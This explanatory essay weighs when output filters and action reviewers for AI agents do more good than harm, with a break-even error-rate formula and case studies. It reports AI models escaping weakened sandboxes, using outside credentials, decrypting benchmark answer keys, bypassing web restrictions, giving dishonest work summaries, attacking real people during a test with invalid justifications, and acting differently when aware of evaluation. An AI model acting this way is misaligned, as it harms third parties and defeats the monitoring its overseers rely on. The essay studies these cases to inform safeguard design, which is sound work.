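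Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. It will then tend to block similar actions until somebody supplies that information, for example by listing the company's trusted servers. Three mistaken blocks in a row are therefore more likely than the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured would suggest. If errors were independent, this would happen about once in 16 million sets of three acceptable actions.

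The user can also approve a blocked action, either from a list of recent blocks or by describing the exact action to the agent.

When OpenAI's Auto-review denies an action, it also gives the agent the reason, and the agent must find a safer route or stop and ask. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the system interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of one exact action, but the reviewer can still deny the retry if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

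Agents recovered far less often in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of a guardrail for agents that use software tools. When the guardrail denied an action without explanation, five models later met the missing requirement, for instance by getting the user's confirmation, for 5.5% of denied actions. When it explained what was missing, they did so for 9.1% and repeated themselves less, and the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of tasks completed rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. *LEANGUARD* counted a recovery only if the agent got the denied action itself approved, while OpenAI counted any acceptable solution. At least one of the models was also very small.

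Sometimes a block leaves the user with no way forward. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, found three episodes in which a coding tool blocked an action the user had clearly authorised. In a related case, a tool rejected a review the user had agreed to because the consent arrived through another task's output, not directly from the user. The tool kept the denial only in memory, so the user couldn't recover it later.

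### Handing over to another model

When Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model, Anthropic's apps show the user which model answered. Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, another guide for developers, now lists Opus 5 as a permitted alternative to Opus 4.8. A fallback suits a misuse filter because a weaker model can still answer most harmless requests while giving less help with harmful ones. It makes less sense for accidental errors, because a weaker model is more likely to make new ones. If a summary contradicts its source, it would usually be better to send the task to a stronger model or return the summary with the error marked.

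A fallback can outlast the request that caused it. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic's system sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that the filter would probably block again. But after a false positive, the user may get the weaker model even for questions the filter would have allowed, so counting only flagged requests would understate the effect of false positives.

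Fallback can also fail without the developer noticing. If the second model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. Calls that an agent's tool makes to a model don't inherit the fallback setting. The refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so a developer who monitors only for errors won't detect it. Anthropic advises developers to record refusals and fallbacks separately and watch for a gap between them.

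### Limits that users could not see

The safeguard that Fable 5 initially applied without telling users targeted requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal signals or making small changes to the model itself.

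Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. The filter would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%.

Researchers and developers objected within hours of the model's release on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell them that it won't. Anthropic agreed the next day to make the limit visible, and told developers that its API would return a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters.

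Anthropic hid the limit so that it could be narrower and harder to probe, which is reasonable for a misuse filter. But hiding it also made it hard for outsiders to check the company's claim of "very few false positives". A user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the filter had weakened it or the model had done badly, and so had little reason to report a false positive. A hidden false positive gives the user a bad answer to a harmless request, which is what an accident filter is meant to prevent.

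In the moment, people may still prefer a vague answer to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated chatbot responses while imagining either a harmless or a harmful reason for asking. Answers that gave general information but no usable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The imagined reason made almost no difference. However, the researchers designed these answers to look cooperative without disclosing that anything was missing. The participants also didn't depend on the answers for real work, unlike the researchers who objected to Fable's hidden limit.

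Replacing an output without telling the user is easier to justify when the replacement is at least as good as the original. If a second attempt corrects a wrong figure in a summary, the user loses nothing by not hearing about the first. The operator should still record the correction, because otherwise a model that often needs a second attempt will look as reliable as one that rarely does.

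## Does a more competent model need less blocking?

As a model makes fewer mistakes, an accident filter prevents less harm but blocks about as many good outputs, so below some error rate it does more harm than good. Newer models seem to cause fewer accidents of some kinds. But people give them more access, so each remaining accident can do more damage.

### The break-even error rate

In the expected-cost formula, *p* is the base error rate, *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate, *H* is the harm of an error that gets through and *C* is the harm of a needless block. On average, the filter prevents harm of *p* × *r* × *H* per request and causes harm of (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*. Setting these equal and solving for *p* gives the error rate at which the filter only just pays for itself:

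break-even error rate = *f* × *C* / (*f* × *C* + *r* × *H*)

With 80% recall, a 1% false positive rate and a missed error 100 times as harmful as a needless block, the break-even error rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 80), or about 1 in 8,000. If the model makes errors more often than that, the filter is worth having. The table shows how the break-even rate changes, with recall still at 80%.

| Harm of a missed error compared with a needless block | Break-even at a 1% false positive rate | Break-even at a 0.1% false positive rate |
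|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 times | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8 million |

Recall matters less than the other values because it varies less. Halving it from 80% to 40% only doubles the break-even rate, from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 4,000, whereas the harm of an error can vary by a factor of thousands.

Claude Code's auto mode offers more realistic values. In March 2026 its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions and caught 83% of real overeager ones. According to Anthropic, a false positive leads to a single retry. Suppose a retry takes the user 30 seconds and an overeager action takes an hour to repair. The break-even rate is then about 1 in 25,000 actions. The 83% figure comes from only 52 cases, but any catch rate from 70% to 91% gives a break-even rate between 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 27,000.

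The formula leaves out the time the filter takes to run. A delay of *k* per check adds *k* to the numerator, which can matter more than the false positives. If each check delays a waiting user by one second, 250 checks add 250 seconds, while the one false positive among them adds 30. The break-even rate rises to about 1 in 2,700. The same delay matters much less in a job that runs overnight.

Showing that a model's error rate has fallen below a break-even rate takes a lot of evidence. If reviewers find no errors in *n* outputs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model errs less than once in 8,000 requests, they would have to read about 24,000 outputs without finding an error. For a rate of 1 in 800,000, they would have to read about 2.4 million.

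### The case for removing filters

A filter that clearly helps when a model errs once in 100 requests can do more harm than good when the model errs once in 10,000, even if the filter stays the same. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind expect general work on capability to reduce mistakes, so on this view an accident filter is a temporary measure.

If an agent becomes much more capable than the filter that checks it, more of their disagreements will presumably come from the filter's mistakes. For example, the filter may flag a sound plan that it can't follow.

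Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees. They wrote in April 2026 that this was not yet possible, though they suggested in a footnote that it might be as soon as late 2026. But employers don't rely on competence alone. People don't review every command a trusted engineer types, but a company may still require a second person to approve the engineer's changes to its live database, because even good engineers occasionally make serious mistakes.

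### Do newer models cause fewer accidents?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Siren, a test of whether agents leave a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something placed outside the sandbox that would help them finish. The test covered more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of faulty sandbox, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The bait included files, passwords and simulated internet services. The instructions sometimes stressed urgency or told the model to search for something, but they never asked or allowed it to leave the sandbox.

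Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable basis for thinking this was allowed. The last counts as misaligned use. The rates of misaligned use come from 杨, and the figures for any use come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which appears to describe the same test.

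| Model | Used credentials or files from outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

Misaligned use fell by more than 90% in the five months between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The newest models still reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, as *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. They seldom used what they found.

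Greater competence may not be why the rate fell. According to 杨, Anthropic hasn't fully established the cause, but its researchers think that training examples and practice tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped. If so, the rate could rise again in a more capable model released without this training.

Siren measures behaviour under temptation, so its rates are much higher than those in ordinary work. Suppose one task in 1,000 offers a similar temptation. Mythos 5 would then misuse something outside its sandbox about once in 3,900 tasks, and the newest models about once in 60,000 to 170,000. With a break-even rate of 1 in 8,000, the filter would be worth having for Mythos 5 but not for the newest models, whose rates are well below that. If an escape did 10,000 times as much harm as a needless block, however, the break-even rate would be 1 in 800,000, and the filter would be worth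 having for all of these models.

The newest models may also behave better because they recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a separate set of Anthropic's tests, in which an investigator used the model's internal signals to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The investigator judged that it had in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The fall in misaligned use is probably too large for test awareness to explain all of it, but the rate in real work could be higher than in the test.

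Figures from real use are also low. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model took some unwanted actions while trying to finish the user's task, and that these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate, less than 1 in 10,000, is slightly below the break-even rate in the first example. But a long task contains many completions, and the figure covers only actions that the monitoring detected.

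Other results are mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A broad assessment can miss a specific weakness. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* described Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, but the model did badly on Siren.

Models have become more honest about their completed work in at least one respect. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of the system card, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases on one test, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. This matters for accidents because users often rely on the summary to learn what an agent has changed. However, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions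 to lie.

Factual errors haven't fallen with every new model either. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. Four months later, the GPT-5 system card reported that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. The two tests differ, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 did better than o1, but they suggest that operators should measure the error rate again for each new model.

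### Training a model to give safer answers

Developers can also train the model to produce output that needs no blocking. OpenAI's "safe completions", which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, are the best-known example. Yuan and colleagues taught the model to choose between three kinds of reply:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without dangerous detail, if a full answer could help someone do harm
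- a polite refusal with a reason and some alternatives, if even general guidance would be unsafe

When asked about the pyrotechnic charge, GPT-5 declined to give the figures, pointed to the relevant fire-safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. This would help a fireworks technician more than a bare refusal, but the technician still wouldn't have the figures, so the reply counts as a partial false positive even though no filter blocked anything.

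Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of the pairs and o3's in 32%. The two models differ in many ways besides this training, but a comparison of otherwise matching models showed a similar gain in helpfulness.

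The training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an automatic grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The training therefore lowers both *H* and *p* in the break-even formula, and both changes weaken the case for a filter.

Safe completions do little about accidents, though. In the controlled comparison, the method left safety on harmless requests about the same, and it doesn't teach an agent which folder the user meant. OpenAI didn't treat it as a complete replacement for filters even against misuse. Yuan and colleagues' summary of the work includes a diagram of GPT-5's safeguards that still shows content filtering as a separate layer.

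Developers could similarly train agents to prefer actions that users can undo, such as archiving old files instead of deleting them. An agent might misread requests just as often, but fixing a mistake would take minutes instead of days.

### More access and more damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because people give more capable agents more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

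The break-even formula depends on *p* and *H* together. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors but the average error does ten times as much damage, the filter prevents as much harm as before. A lower error rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter can be removed, unless the operator also knows how the agent's access has changed.

Agents also take far more actions than they used to, but that alone doesn't strengthen the case for a filter. Ten times as many actions bring ten times as many accidents and false positives, so the break-even rate stays the same. Task difficulty is more likely to make a difference, because people tend to give a better model harder tasks, and its error rate may therefore fall more slowly in use than on a fixed test.

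According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes, such as misreading a situation, but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt the answer key. A weaker model probably could not have done the last of these.

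Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. The known cases had minimal impact, but they could only have happened with an agent that had access to the real internet.

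### Mistakes that are harder to catch

A better model may mainly stop making the errors that a filter would have caught. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers and the filter catches 80 of them. A new model avoids 75 of those 80 obvious errors, but only five of the 20 that the filter missed. It makes 20 errors, and the filter catches five. The unchanged filter's recall has fallen from 80% to 25%.

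If a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a needless block, the filter still prevents five times as much harm as its roughly 100 false positives cause. But it now misses most errors, so it protects much less than its old test results suggest. An operator who installs a new model should therefore measure the filter's recall on that model's mistakes.

A model and its checker may also make the same mistakes. Two studies from 2025 found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues) also found that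 models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Both studies relied largely on standard test questions, so they don't show how often an agent and its filter misread the same instruction. Shared errors could still weaken a filter substantially. If a checker shares 30% of the model's errors and therefore misses them, and catches 80% of the rest, it catches 56% overall, so 44% of errors get through instead of 20%. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the checker would rate the shared errors as correct. A different kind of check, such as comparison with a source document or a trial run in a copy of the workspace, would probably help more.

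A capable model can also produce convincing reasons for a bad action. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task by tampering with software they might use. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

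Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that a separate check can catch some errors even if it uses the same model, provided that it prompts the model directly about the harm and does not rely on the agent's own justification.

### Erratic failures on long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or erratically. If the right answer to a question is A, a model that always picks B has a consistent error, while one that picks B, C and D in turn has an erratic one. The researchers had models answer each question at least 30 times in most of their experiments, then split the error into two parts:

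error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the erratic part. Here, "incoherence" means variance's share of the total error. It runs from 0, if the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, if its mistakes follow no pattern.

The models' errors became more erratic as they reasoned longer or took more actions, whether they were answering science questions, doing coding tasks or answering questions about AI safety. The difficulty of the questions does not alone explain this, because when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer attempts were more erratic, although about as accurate.

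Model size had a less uniform effect. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to follow a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. Larger versions learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

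A model's incoherence can rise while its erratic error falls, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 5, and a new one has 1 and 3. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 75%, but erratic error has fallen by 40% and total error by 60%. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors overall. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

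Erratic errors are in some ways easier for a filter to handle than consistent ones. A checker is less likely to share a mistake that the model itself wouldn't repeat, and methods such as semantic entropy detect errors that change from one attempt to the next. Retrying also helps. In one experiment, averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged.

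That remedy works much better for text than for actions, because a chatbot can write ten answers before giving the user one, while an agent that deletes a database can't undo the deletion by trying again. Erratic behaviour also makes testing less reliable, since an agent that completes a task safely 30 times may still fail on the 31st attempt. The findings therefore support keeping a filter on irreversible steps in long tasks, where retries and clean test records offer little protection.

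### Better checkers

Better models can also make better filters. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user wanted. They also give a reason for using a separate reviewer even if it is no more capable than the agent. The agent has to finish the task, so it is under pressure to treat a permission boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether a single action should go ahead.

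A lower false positive rate lowers the break-even error rate almost in proportion. If a new generation of models makes a tenth as many errors, and a filter built on it wrongly blocks a tenth as many good outputs, the filter is about as worthwhile as before. The case for removing the filter is strongest when the model has improved and the filter hasn't, but an operator could then upgrade the filter instead.

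Anthropic has tested a checker that improves automatically with the model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved, whether it refused, how urgently a person should review the case, and why. This takes little computing power because Claude has already processed the conversation.

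At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those with a high priority for review. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier, so it leaves out any harmful conversations that both self-assessment and the classifier missed. Self-assessment also runs after the response, so in this form it can find misuse for later review but can't stop an answer.

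The method might work less well against accidents, because the model has to recognise its own mistake rather than just a problem in somebody else's request. A model that believed a folder was safe to delete may well believe it again a moment later. Mythos 5's answers to direct questions suggest that this isn't always so, but Zhang and colleagues designed and tested the method for misuse.

### Blocking less without removing the filter

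An operator doesn't have to choose between keeping a filter as it is and removing it. A better model usually justifies a higher threshold, so that the filter stops only outputs with stronger signs of error. Suppose a warning sign is *s* times as common among bad outputs as among good ones. Blocking the outputs that show it reduces the expected harm if

*s* > (*C* / *H*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a needless block and the model errs once in 100 outputs, *s* must be above about 1 to justify a block, so almost any sign of trouble is enough. At one error in 1,000 outputs, *s* must be above 10, and at one in 10,000, above 100. At these higher thresholds, the filter blocks far fewer good outputs but still stops the most obvious disasters. If *H* rises as fast as *p* falls, the threshold should stay the same.

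Limiting the damage an agent can do also reduces the need for blocking, whatever the model's error rate. Anthropic found that putting Claude Code in a sandbox cut its requests for permission by 84%. If passwords never enter the sandbox, the agent can't leak them, so no filter has to check for leaks. Clear instructions also reduce the need for blocking. According to 杨, telling the models in Siren what kind of sandbox they were in, what its limits were, and to stop and report when they lacked permission cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. When these instructions were combined with auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

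Operators don't always revisit a block when the technology improves. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Eight years later, Grant and Hill of the *New York Times* tested the app for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos in their pictures, but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Google told them that the benefit of restoring the labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

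The break-even formula offers some support for Google's decision. The insult does great harm, while a missing label is a small inconvenience to someone looking for zoo pictures, so even a very low error rate could justify the block. But a single repeat of the error would embarrass Google around the world, whereas few users would notice or complain about a search that finds nothing. A company in that position has little reason to collect the evidence that would let it lift a block. Google could have withheld the label only when the app also detected a person in the picture, though this narrower rule would have failed whenever the app didn't recognise the person.
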